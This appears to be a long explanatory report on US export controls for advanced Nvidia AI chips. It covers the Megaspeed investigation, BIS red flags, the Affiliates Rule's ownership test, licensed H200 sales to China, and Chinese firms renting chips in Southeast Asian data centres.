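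Singapore's police had been looking into several technology companies, including Megaspeed, since February 2025 over possible false declarations in server purchases. *House Foreign Affairs Is Pulling on a Thread That Could Unravel Much* (2026), published by the conservative US site RedState, reports that on 24 June the police accompanied US officials to a Megaspeed site, interviewed Alice Huang and impounded her passport. They eventually released her, and The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* quotes Wong as saying there was "no basis for further prosecution", but the inquiry into the company continues.

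The US government waited another 17 months, until 23 November 2026, to add Megaspeed to the Entity List. It also listed six affiliated or linked companies, including Swiftdata, Speedmatrix and Apex. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reports a presumption of denial for all seven. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that four agencies had wanted the listing for months, and the joint statement did not explain the delay, as RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026) points out.

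A listing is a trade measure and requires no proof of a crime. Alibaba calls Apex's inclusion a mistake and denies ever diverting restricted chips, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls, and it has hired outside lawyers for an internal inquiry.

### Singapore's earlier server-fraud case

Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, so any charge there must be for breaking Singaporean law. It has brought such a case before. In early 2025 police arrested two Singaporeans and a Chinese citizen over Dell and Supermicro servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, as the Ukrainian site BIN.ua reported in *ЗМІ*. Prosecutors charged the three with fraud. The servers' stated destination was Malaysia, but the authorities suspected they had gone further. According to Khaleej Times, four people now face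 charges in the case, which is unrelated to Megaspeed.

The alleged offence is deception, as with the forgery charges in Taiwan, so a Singapore court does not have to decide whether anyone broke a US rule. Singapore's police are looking for the same kind of false statement in Megaspeed's purchases. But if Megaspeed told its suppliers that the servers were for its own data centres in Malaysia, and then installed them there, that statement was true no matter who later logged in.

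### Why a cloud company is hard to check

Almost everything that would look suspicious in another buyer can be normal business for a cloud company. It orders thousands of GPUs to rent them out, keeps servers in boxes until the power or cabling is ready, and moves them between subsidiaries as demand shifts. Large payments from China can be rental fees.

This makes it hard for outsiders to tell diversion from remote use. To find out whether hardware has left, an inspector has to account for every server at sites in several countries, ideally at the same time, because a hall full of running machines shows only that those machines are still there. Even a complete count wouldn't show who uses the servers. For that, the inspector needs contracts, payment records and login data, which won't show whether other servers went to Shanghai.

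Even complete contracts may not settle whether a Chinese customer was lawfully renting systems or, in effect, buying them. Apex's $2.12 billion deposit covered a specific number of systems, which looks much like having Megaspeed buy them on Apex's behalf. The answer depends on unpublished terms, such as who bore the risk if the systems sat idle and who could decide to move them.

### The May 2025 red flags

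On 13 May 2025, the same month it asked Nvidia for records, BIS published *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The guidance adds 11 red flags to the agency's older list and recommends seven kinds of check for new customers and cloud providers, especially those outside a group of close US partners.

A seller should look up when the customer was founded, who ultimately owns it and whether its business fits the order. It should tell the customer that US export rules apply, and get a signed certificate naming the end user and the end use. The data centre should confirm in writing that the end user may operate there and that it has the infrastructure for the servers. BIS recommends confirming this through a site visit or an independent auditor, with extra scrutiny of data centres of 10 megawatts or more. A cloud provider should also attest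 that it isn't giving companies from restricted countries access to train AI models.

The table compares each flag with what has become public about Megaspeed. Several of the details came out in October 2025, when Senator Tom Cotton wrote to the Commerce Department asking it to investigate. Newsmax's *Cotton to Lutnick* (2025) describes the letter. Cotton was relaying allegations, some of which remain unconfirmed.

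| Red flag in the guidance | Megaspeed | When public |
|---|---|---|
| No advanced chips received before October 2022 | Match: it launched as a cloud business in 2023 | 2023, in company filings |
| Chips received before October 2022, then a sharp increase | No known purchases that early | – |
| Residential address and no other place of use | No match: the servers were for data centres | – |
| Little online presence, or websites that differ by language | Weak match: it had a website, but the phone number on it reached a private home, according to IBTimes Australia | November 2026 |
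| Unknown installation address, or unclear headquarters of the ultimate parent | Partial match: a former 7Road company with a new Singapore owner | 2023, in filings; October 2025, in the press |
| Recipient whose business doesn't need many AI chips | No match: a cloud company needs them | – |
| Address shared with a party on a US restricted list | No known match; Cotton alleged only that chips came through the sanctioned firm Inspur | October 2025 |
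| End user without premises of its own | Partial match: thinly staffed offices, according to Cotton, and an owner that shares the company secretary's address | October 2025 and November 2026 |
| Buyer in a country where these chips already need a licence | No match: the US added Singapore and Malaysia only later | November 2026 |
| Data centre that can't confirm enough power, cooling or space | Unresolved: US officials reportedly found chips still in boxes in Malaysia | October 2025 |
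| Cloud provider that can't confirm its users aren't headquartered in China | Strong match: Alibaba was an "anchor partner" | From 2023, by GZERO Media's account; Apex contracts in December 2026 |

Megaspeed most clearly matched two red flags: it was a new buyer and it had a Chinese customer. Nvidia could see from its own sales records that Megaspeed was new, but so was nearly every company that started renting out GPUs after 2022. Serving Chinese customers was usually legal. A compliance officer could have noted both flags and still approved the sale in good faith.

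Checking founding dates would have helped even less. BIS suggests looking for customers founded after October 2022, but Megaspeed was legally founded in 2015. To see the problem, a seller had to notice that Megaspeed had changed its name or look at Swiftdata, which was a few weeks old when one of its directors joined Megaspeed's board. Ownership was therefore the most useful question to pursue from documents alone, and the relevant filings were available before most of the purchases.

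Most of the purchases also came before the guidance. Its red flags could have influenced only the last few weeks of sales before Nvidia decided to stop selling to Megaspeed, although the agency's older red flags already applied.

### Nvidia's vetting and the December testimony

The Taiwan case depended on Nvidia's checks of end users and their sites. GZERO Media reports that Nvidia often leaves these checks to local salespeople, its own or Super Micro's, who have an incentive to sell. A salesperson who raised doubts about Megaspeed would have put the region's largest account at risk. In October 2026, Dent reported in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* that US officials had pointed to gaps in Nvidia's due diligence.

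On 3 December, Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee why Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed. According to IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks*, he testified that Nvidia teams had visited Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia and reported no evidence of diversion. Some equipment was still in boxes, awaiting installation. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, stopped shipments after learning that Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let the team inspect some of the boxes. Huang couldn't say when Nvidia had told the Commerce Department.

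If this is accurate, a physical check caught something the paperwork had missed. It would also weaken the teams' finding of no evidence, because they may not have seen inside all the boxes. The ban may also have been incomplete. Chris McGuire, a China technology expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, says Megaspeed kept buying chips after June 2025, and has asked whether the no-sell list covered Speedmatrix and an Indonesian subsidiary. A Malaysian subsidiary did much of the buying, so a ban on the Singapore parent alone might have changed little.

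Huang attributed the smuggling to "our customer's customer's customer", according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*. He was more cautious about Megaspeed in his written statement, quoted in Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026). He said he "did not believe" Megaspeed was diverting chips, had seen the recent reports and wanted to get to the bottom of them. He added that he didn't think Nvidia had ever supplied restricted chips to buyers that it believed to be diverters.

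That doesn't settle whether Nvidia complied with the law. The EAR defines knowledge broadly, so what the sales and inspection teams saw in Malaysia matters more than what the chief executive believed. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said after Teter's closed-door testimony that Nvidia probably had "controls like a video game chip making company", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Mast is a critic of Nvidia, and Teter's testimony is not public.

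Huang testified that he had an affair with Alice Huang from late 2024 until early 2026. It continued after Nvidia had stopped selling to her company, a decision he says he learned of only later. Some US officials suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence, but the Justice Department has reached no conclusion and China calls the claim groundless. Huang says he did not believe it and gave her no confidential information. By his dates, the affair began too late to explain Nvidia's quick approval of Megaspeed in 2023, but it gave him a conflict of interest as chief executive while his staff were deciding whether to trust a major customer.

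On 30 November, three days before the hearing, Nvidia announced that a chief compliance officer, a chief security officer and a vice-president for global intelligence and national security would report to Huang. The intelligence team is to assess the risks of customers as well as products. Nvidia also promised further inspections after delivery, and it will require cloud providers outside the United States that rent out its chips to use its tracking software.

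Nvidia first planned for its compliance chief to report to a board committee, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's new chief compliance officer will report directly to Jensen Huang*, but the officer will now report to both Huang and the board. In Singh's *Nvidia is hiring compliance team as Huang prepares to face US lawmakers*, John Busenbark, a management professor at the University of Notre Dame, expects the post to be "more ceremonial than substantive". Adrian Balfour, who runs the advisory firm Envorso, considers reporting to both normal. In The Straits Times' *Nvidia puts new compliance chief under CEO Jensen Huang, raising governance concerns*, he says that what matters is which of the two can hire and fire the officer and set the officer's pay, which Nvidia has not disclosed.

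## Hidden owners: front companies, licensed sales and the 50 percent rule

When BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List, it also had to name six linked companies, because a listing doesn't automatically extend to subsidiaries. BIS wrote a rule in September 2025 to change this, then suspended it six weeks later. A listed company can therefore still order goods through an unlisted subsidiary. Advanced AI chips have a second safeguard, since a buyer with a Chinese ultimate parent needs a licence wherever the buyer is located, but this only works if the seller identifies the parent.

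### What a search by name misses

Sellers usually screen a customer by looking up its name in the Consolidated Screening List, a US government database of restricted parties. If nothing comes up, the seller knows only that no agency has listed a company under that name.

BIS explains in the Federal Register's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) that a listing traditionally covered a company's branches in the same country, even under another name, but not its legally separate subsidiaries. A listed firm could therefore order through a new subsidiary. BIS then had to identify that subsidiary and publish another rule to list it, and the owner could respond by registering another company, which is much quicker than listing one.

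A front company need not have a listed owner. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* (2026) describes two US prosecutions of this kind, both resting on allegations. ALX Solutions, a California company, was founded 20 days after BIS began requiring licences for the chips in the case. Its two operators allegedly sent chips to China through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia and declared them as low-technology goods. About $1 million came from a Chinese company, although the declared end users were elsewhere. Janford Realtor, a Florida company with no legitimate role in the chip industry, allegedly ordered chips using fake contracts for customers in Malaysia and Thailand, and received nearly $4 million in wire transfers from China.

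Tracing either company's shareholders might have revealed nothing useful, because their link to China was the money. Morrison Foerster therefore advises banks to look for payments from companies that don't match the end users on the shipping documents. ALX also failed a BIS end-use check in Singapore.

### The Affiliates Rule and its ownership test

The rule that BIS suspended, the Affiliates Rule, took effect on 29 September 2025. It extends Entity List restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties together own 50 per cent or more, directly or through other companies. BIS copied the test from the Treasury, which has long used it for financial sanctions. The rule also covers companies owned by parties on a separate list of military end users and by some sanctioned parties.

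Suppose Parent, a Chinese company, is on the Entity List. It owns 60 per cent of Holding in Hong Kong. Holding owns 50 per cent of Cloud in Malaysia, and Cloud owns 49 per cent of Data in Thailand. Holding, Cloud and Data have no other listed owners.

| Company | Direct owner and stake | Parent's share, multiplied through | Search by name | Under the Affiliates Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | – | – | Match | Listed |
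| Holding | Parent, 60% | 60% | No match | Treated as listed |
| Cloud | Holding, 50% | 60% × 50% = 30% | No match | Treated as listed |
| Data | Cloud, 49% | 30% × 49% = 14.7% | No match | Not covered, but a red flag |

The 50 percent rule applies separately to each link in a chain of ownership. Suppose Parent, a listed company, owns 60 per cent of Holding, which owns half of Cloud. Holding counts as listed because Parent owns more than half of it, and Cloud counts as listed because Holding owns half of it. A seller who multiplied the stakes would put Parent's share of Cloud at 30 per cent and wrongly clear the sale. In a similar BIS example, two listed companies own 35 and 15 per cent of a third. Their stakes add up to 50 per cent, so the rule covers the third company and a fourth company that it half owns. If the two listed owners face different restrictions, the stricter ones apply.

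Data falls outside the rule by one percentage point. If another listed company bought 1 per cent of it, listed companies' combined stake would reach 50 per cent and the rule would cover Data. Holding could also take Cloud outside the rule by selling 1 per cent of Cloud's shares to a friend.

Parent may well control Data anyway, through board seats or a cooperative majority shareholder. However, the rule counts ownership, not control, as the National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) points out, and it does not cover companies in the United States, such as ALX and Janford. BIS treats a significant minority stake or shared board members as a red flag that calls for more checks. It can also list a company below the threshold by name, and it asked for comments on whether 50 per cent was too high.

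PC Gamer's *The WSJ says it's tracked how 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips ended up* retells a Wall Street Journal investigation that involves a real minority stake. Inspur, a Chinese group that the US blacklisted in 2023, owns a third of the parent company of Aivres, a server maker in Silicon Valley. Aivres bought 32 racks with 2,300 Blackwell chips from Nvidia and sold them for about $100 million to an Indonesian telecoms company whose client was a Shanghai AI start-up. The Affiliates Rule would not have covered Aivres, because a third is less than half and because Aivres is in the United States. PC Gamer places the racks in China, but it also cites export lawyers who considered the deal lawful, which they would probably not have thought if the racks had gone to China without a licence.

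The biggest change for sellers under the Affiliates Rule is that they must find out who owns their customers. Under the old standard, BIS had to find a listed company's subsidiaries. Liability is strict, so a seller can break the rule without knowing about the listed owner. A seller who knows that a listed party has a stake in a customer, but can't establish its size, must determine the size before shipping, apply for a licence or find an exception that applies.

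BIS concedes that checking a customer's ownership takes longer than searching a list, especially when the owner is a private company in a country with poor records. It expected the Entity List change to produce only about 170 more licence applications a year. That figure is a poor measure of the rule's reach, since sellers may drop a customer whose application BIS would probably refuse.

### Suspended until January 2027

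BIS suspended the rule from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce in which China suspended its restrictions on exports of rare earth minerals, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). The suspension was due to end a year later, but on 9 November 2026 BIS extended it through 10 January 2027, the date to which the two governments had extended the truce. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that BIS left the text of the rule unchanged and set aside the public comments for later. Unless BIS acts again, the rule will take effect again when the extension ends.

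Lawyers at Crowell & Moring advise that sellers must still determine the size of a listed party's stake while the 50 percent rule is suspended. That is doubtful, because the duty comes from a red flag that BIS added to part 732 of the regulations, and the Federal Register notice of November 2025 suspends all of the rule's amendments, including those to part 732. But the older red flags remain in force, including the one for orders whose ultimate owner is uncertain, so a seller who ignores an obvious sign of a listed owner still takes a legal risk.

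### The terms for selling H200s to China

The hidden-owner problem also affects sales that the US government approves. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, then its second most powerful chip, to China for a 25 per cent fee (Reuters' *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025)). The Bureau of Industry and Security set the terms in its January 2026 rule, which allows case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000, about a third above the H100's, and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify.

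The concession applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. A Chinese company that wants an H200 for a subsidiary in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial, as does anyone who wants to send one to China from a third country.

To qualify, an exporter must make nine certifications. Several protect American customers. The sale must not delay their orders or use factory capacity needed for their chips, and the total computing power of a chip model exported to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to US customers. The exporter must also confirm that the chips are not for military use and that no party to the deal is on the Entity List.

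The company receiving the chips must describe how it screens its own customers, and the exporter passes the description to BIS. If the recipient plans to rent out the chips, BIS also gets a list of intended remote users who are in China or seven other countries, or whose parent companies are. The exporter must also describe the site's physical security. Unless BIS agrees, the recipient may not give the weights (the numbers that make up a finished model) of models trained on the chips to anyone not listed in the licence.

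Finally, an independent laboratory in the United States has to test a sample from each shipment. The laboratory cannot have a financial interest in the deal or a Chinese parent. It checks that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter declared, which would catch a forbidden chip sold as an H200. The laboratory doesn't examine the buyer, and none of the nine certifications requires an independent check of the buyer's owners or premises. However, BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of the certifications by whatever methods it thinks fit.

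The suspension of the Affiliates Rule weakens these terms. If the rule were in force, the ban on Entity List parties would also cover a Chinese buyer in which listed firms own half the shares. For now, the ban covers only the firms that BIS has named.

The 25 per cent payment is a tariff on chips entering the United States, legally separate from BIS's January rule. Trump imposed it a day after BIS issued the rule. Nvidia's H200s come from Taiwan, so the government can collect the tariff only if they pass through the United States on their way to China. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* lists the payment among the rule's conditions, but the rule doesn't mention it.

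### What the licence records show

On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released records of the licences. Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) puts BIS's approvals between December 2025 and May 2026 at 879,000 chips, about a quarter of the 3.4 million for which companies had sought permission. Freedom Bunker, a much less established outlet, gives a matching figure of 879,868 chips in 21 applications in *Revealed* (2026).

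Reuters lists 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. Together that is 272,000 chips, or 31 per cent of the 879,000 approved. All four companies are now on a Pentagon list of alleged Chinese military companies, which is separate from the Entity List. Chris McGuire, the former US official who also criticised Nvidia's handling of Megaspeed, called their share "astonishing" in Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026).

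But the Pentagon had listed only Tencent when the chips were approved, according to Business Today. The Pentagon added the other three in February 2026, quickly withdrew them, and listed them again in June. So 17 per cent of the approved chips were for a company on the list at the time. BIS also rejected most of Alibaba's request for about 950,000 chips.

Far fewer chips have reached China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had told clients it hoped to begin deliveries before mid-February, with 40,000 to 80,000 H200s from stock. By May it had delivered none, and in July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Business Today reports that sales then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter to October. That would be roughly 100,000 chips at the price of about $23,000 each that Hsu agreed to pay Lenovo in the Texas case. The estimate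 is crude, since Hsu's order mixed H100s with H200s and Nvidia's own prices may differ. Nvidia has since stopped all H200 shipments to China, including those BIS had approved.

### Approved companies with empty offices

New Matrix, one of the companies that passed the Commerce Department's review, was less than a year and a half old. New York Times reporters looked for it in Beijing, and The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026) carries their account. When New Matrix was approved, its registered address was in a compound where thousands of other firms are registered on paper. It later moved its address to an industrial park, where the reporters found a bare shell with wires hanging from the ceiling. The building's directory didn't list the company, and the property managers had no record of it.

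Two of the main owners of New Matrix also appear in the records of companies connected to Wise Road, a Chinese private equity fund. BIS put Wise Road on the Entity List in 2024 for helping the Chinese government acquire sensitive chip companies. Two analysts who studied the records thought New Matrix might be a front for firms associated with the fund.

Maginfra, another recently created company with a licence, also had a deserted office when a reporter visited in September. Analysts believe it is an offshoot of Inspur, with which it shares staff and patents. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, called both firms "fake companies", Freedom Bunker reports. An empty office doesn't prove a company has no operations elsewhere, and nobody has shown that either firm diverted chips.

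New Matrix and Maginfra both appear to have had approval to assemble chips into servers for other customers. Their identity matters because an assembler handles the chips before the final customer receives them. Yet the January rule requires customer-screening procedures and a description of physical security only from the "ultimate consignee", the company at the end of the chain. If BIS treated New Matrix and Maginfra as intermediaries, those requirements applied to their customers instead.

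It is far from certain that the Affiliates Rule would have stopped either approval. The reporting on New Matrix links its owners to people and companies associated with Wise Road, but doesn't establish that the fund itself holds half the shares. The evidence on Maginfra concerns staff and patents. Zhejiang Yindun Cloud Technology, a third approved company, has executives who are related to the founder of Range, a cloud provider that has served military contractors. A licensing officer ought to ask about such ties, but an ownership percentage doesn't measure them.

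### The case for licensing and the case against

Supporters of licensed sales argue first that licensing makes the trade more visible, and BIS says its conditions give it more information about what is going to China. A licence application names the buyer and states the quantity, neither of which is available for servers that leave a New Jersey warehouse labelled as "adapters". But two Democratic lawmakers, Elizabeth Warren and Gregory Meeks, asked in December 2025 for details of every approval within 48 hours, and the House committee did not release its records until the following November. The information in an application is also of limited use if no one checks on the buyer, and Liza Tobin, a former China director at the National Security Council, told the Times she doubted that either Commerce or Nvidia was checking whether buyers followed the terms.

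A 25 per cent tariff on $2.4 billion of chips would also bring in $600 million, if the customs value matched the sale price. Nvidia has more money at stake than the Treasury. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put China's AI market at $50 billion.

The strategic argument is that Chinese companies that can buy American chips will keep depending on them. Huang says that protecting Chinese chipmakers from American competition "only strengthens them abroad", according to The Korea Times. Trump made a similar point about reducing demand for Chinese chips. Kessler said in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release (2026) that sales under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

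Opponents reply that the chips are valuable to China no matter who makes the next generation. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told a House hearing that the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). Mast warned at a hearing that month that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if Nvidia could sell to it freely, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). The January rule does not let Nvidia sell freely, since it caps the volume and excludes the company's best chips.

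John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, disputed the premise that Chinese chips were catching up. In a letter described in Reuters' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*, he wrote that Huawei's recent gains came from a chip it had obtained illegally, through shell companies, from suppliers in Taiwan and South Korea. He expected Huawei's next chip, made only in Chinese factories, to be worse. If he is right, by selling the H200 the United States would be giving up an advantage to fend off a competitor that the controls were already holding back.

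Licensed sales also complicate enforcement. Finding an H200 in China used to be evidence of a crime, because every one there was contraband, but now an investigator must first check whether a licence covers it. Morrison Foerster expects that monitoring licence conditions will require more staff as licensed trade grows, and Congress has raised BIS's 2026 budget by 23 per cent.

Another difficulty with the dependence argument is that the Chinese government understands it too. Beijing has been slow to let its companies buy H200s, partly because it wants them to use Chinese chips. Even in the quarter to October, the best so far, H200 sales to China made up only about 2.2 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue.

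## Renting restricted chips in third countries

A Chinese company can rent restricted chips in a data centre in Malaysia, Thailand or Indonesia and transfer only the finished model to China. It doesn't have to smuggle servers, hide who owns them or wait for a licence to buy them. Until November 2026, lawyers and researchers generally thought such rentals were lawful, even for companies that would have needed a licence to buy the same chips.

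### How one developer trained a model in Malaysia

The fullest description of such a rental is in Huang and Lin (2025), *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs by Flying Suitcases*, a Wall Street Journal report about an unnamed AI developer in China.

Someone outside China first has to buy the servers. Adam Ooi, a director at a Malaysian family office (a firm that manages a wealthy family's money), invested $5 million in one fund that does this. The fund's manager signed up customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia, then bought hundreds of Nvidia servers for a data centre in Malaysia. Ooi recalled the fund telling him to move fast "before the rules tighten up".

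The unnamed developer first rented from the Malaysian data centre in July 2024, through a subsidiary in Singapore. Nvidia and the companies that sell its servers then began auditing end users more strictly. In late 2024 the data centre asked the developer to rent through a Malaysian company instead. Both thought this might attract less scrutiny. The developer registered a company in Kuala Lumpur, with three Malaysian citizens as directors and an offshore holding company as its parent. A supplier who looked it up would have found no obvious link to China.

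By March 2025 the developer was renting about 300 servers. If each held the usual eight GPUs, that would be 2,400 chips.

The next step was to get the training data to them. Engineers in China spent more than eight weeks preparing the data and adjusting the training program, because large changes would be hard once the data had left the country. Four of them then flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. Together the drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips. On an earlier trip they had packed all the drives in one piece of luggage, but this time they spread them out to avoid suspicion at Malaysian customs.

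They flew because sending the data over the internet could have taken months, which is plausible for a modest connection. At a steady 100 million bits per second, sending 80 terabytes takes 74 days. A connection ten times as fast would take about a week, so a company that had one could send the data online instead of flying it.

The engineers loaded the data onto the servers to train the model, and later returned to China with a much smaller load, several hundred gigabytes of results that included the model's parameters, or weights. At the same 100 million bits per second, 500 gigabytes takes about 11 hours to send, so the developer could have transferred the model overnight. Customs officers have almost no chance of stopping a file transfer, though they have a reasonable chance of noticing 60 hard drives.

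If renting was lawful, the developer probably set up a company with no visible Chinese parent because suppliers had stricter requirements than the law. A data centre that admitted to having a Chinese customer might have lost its supply of chips even if no regulator had objected. Whether the arrangement was dishonest depends on what the data centre told its suppliers about the Malaysian company. Huang and Lin write that there are usually several intermediaries between the Chinese user and the American chip company, which makes it hard to tell whether anyone is breaking a rule.

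### ByteDance, Alibaba and Moonshot

Large Chinese companies have reportedly arranged to use far more than 300 servers. w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* describes a plan for ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to use 36,000 Blackwell chips through a company called Aolani. At eight chips per server, that would be 4,500 servers, 15 times what the unnamed developer rented.

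The report relies on unnamed people, and its headline claims more than its text, according to which Aolani had not yet acquired the chips. An Aolani spokesperson said the company was then operating about $100 million worth of hardware, 4% of the value of the planned purchase. Aolani planned to buy the chips from Aivres, the server maker whose parent company is partly owned by Inspur.

According to w.media, Chinese companies train their models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia and can then run them in China on local chips, such as Huawei's. Training takes thousands of fast chips working together, while running a finished model for customers, called inference, can be done on weaker ones. ByteDance also has an ordinary business reason to want some capacity abroad, since it earns a quarter of its revenue outside China.

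In Alibaba's best-documented arrangement, its subsidiary Apex agreed with Megaspeed on a $2.12 billion deposit. If Apex was only renting chips, the deal was the same kind as ByteDance's. The US government has nonetheless blacklisted Apex, over Alibaba's objection.

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on 22 July 2026 that Moonshot AI had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had also "accessed GB300s in Thailand", probably for training. Moonshot is the Beijing company that develops the Kimi models. In the same post, which The Tribune's *Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3* quotes, Kratsios accused Moonshot of training its K3 model on the outputs of Fable, a model made by the American company Anthropic.

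Acquiring servers and accessing them have different legal consequences. Moonshot would have needed a US licence to buy GB300 servers, which contain Blackwell chips, anywhere in the world. If it rented time on someone else's GB300s in Thailand, it probably broke no US rule in force that July. AsiaOne's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable* merges the two claims and says Moonshot used the servers it acquired in Thailand, which would be more serious. The quoted post gives no seller, quantity or date for either claim. Moonshot did not immediately respond to a request for comment, and the Chinese embassy in Washington called Kratsios's comments "entirely unfounded".

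### Why renting seemed lawful

The legal basis for this market was a letter written in January 2009, long before the United States controlled AI chips. A company had asked whether the export rules applied to selling computing capacity over the internet, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) replied that they did not. The EAR cover the movement of goods, software and technology, and a provider that lets a customer run programs on its computers doesn't send the customer any of these.

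According to the letter, this also meant that the provider didn't have to ask about a customer's nationality, since the service was outside the rules. And the provider was not the exporter when a foreign customer took its results home, because the customer got the main benefit of moving them. A modern equivalent of those results would be a model's weights.

The permission did not cover sending the customer controlled software or unpublished technical instructions, which counted as exporting them. Americans also could not provide computing power if they knew it would directly assist a chemical or biological weapons programme anywhere, or a missile programme in certain countries. The letter warned that different facts might lead to different obligations, so it did not guarantee that the same rules would apply to renting out thousands of AI chips.

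BIS applied the same reasoning five years later in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), which was about customers who use a program on a provider's server without downloading it. BIS concluded that no software leaves the country when a foreign user sends data to an American server and receives processed data back. The opinion covers software and bears only indirectly on chips, but it confirmed that BIS did not regard remote use as an export.

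Both opinions left open whether shipping servers to a data centre requires a licence when the servers will be rented to a restricted-country company. The rental might not be an export, but the shipment certainly is. The October 2023 rule required a licence for advanced chips "for" a restricted-country company, and if Aolani buys servers in order to rent them to ByteDance, someone could argue that the chips are for ByteDance.

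The common, narrower reading was that the chips were for the company that bought and operated them, and that its tenant only received a service. The rule's history supports this reading. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the rule, it also asked for public comments, and its first question was about access to computing through cloud providers. BIS would have had less reason to ask if it had thought the word "for" already covered renting.

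Heim and Egan (2023) answered that question in December in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, writing that the controls did not stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips through the cloud. A law firm's analysis in The Legal 500, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), describes the legal position before November 2026 the same way and bases this reading on the two opinions. BIS reinterpreted the 2023 wording in its remote access rule.

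Thea Kendler, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under President Biden, told Huang and Lin that remote access was something "we were consistently concerned about". In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped chip purchases by many countries. Kendler said that foreign buyers would have had to accept security conditions, which might have included keeping Chinese companies off the chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In guidance to industry that month, it warned companies about customers who train models for China but did not forbid the rentals.

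The Diffusion Rule would also have controlled the weights of some advanced models. It was the closest the United States came to regulating the last step of the process, when the renter transfers the trained model back to its home country. The Legal 500 reports that BIS never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

### The May 2026 guidance on subsidiaries

The end of the Diffusion Rule also caused confusion about who could buy chips. In 2023 BIS had required a licence for chip sales to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. For the most powerful chips, the Diffusion Rule moved that requirement into a new section that applied worldwide. When BIS stopped enforcing the new section, some companies asked whether the older requirement for subsidiaries had lapsed too. If it had, a Chinese group might have been able to buy the chips outright through a subsidiary in Malaysia.

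On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stated in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the requirement still applied and had applied since November 2023. A spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the guidance clarified existing rules. But BIS also told legitimate data-centre operators that they could keep using and servicing the chips they already had until further notice. It did not order anyone to shut down chips that a Chinese subsidiary had bought during the year of uncertainty.

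The guidance does not mention renting. During the summer of 2026, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur therefore needed a licence to buy a server, but apparently not to rent the same server from a Malaysian company.

### Johor and the limits of Malaysian law

Much of this renting happens in Johor, where Chinese technology companies reportedly lease about 65 per cent of data-centre capacity. Analysts cited by The Korea Times say that many data centres in Southeast Asia serve large Chinese companies for training and inference. Malaysia as a whole has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021 and approved 117 projects, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*.

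Malaysia imported $3.4 billion of AI chips and other processors from Taiwan in March and April 2025, more than in all of 2024, according to Taiwanese trade figures cited by Huang and Lin. The figure covers imports for all customers, so it doesn't measure Chinese use. In one case, though, a Beijing company took over the lease on 200 AI servers that a Malaysian data centre had set aside for an American cloud company.

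After the story of the hard drives came out in June 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry promised to check whether anyone had broken local law. There was little law to apply, because servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods in Malaysia, as the ministry acknowledged in a statement carried in Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports that the country is being used* (2025). The ministry said data centres were "free to make their own commercial decisions" but warned that evading export controls was illegal. China's foreign ministry replied that it requires Chinese companies to follow local laws wherever they operate.

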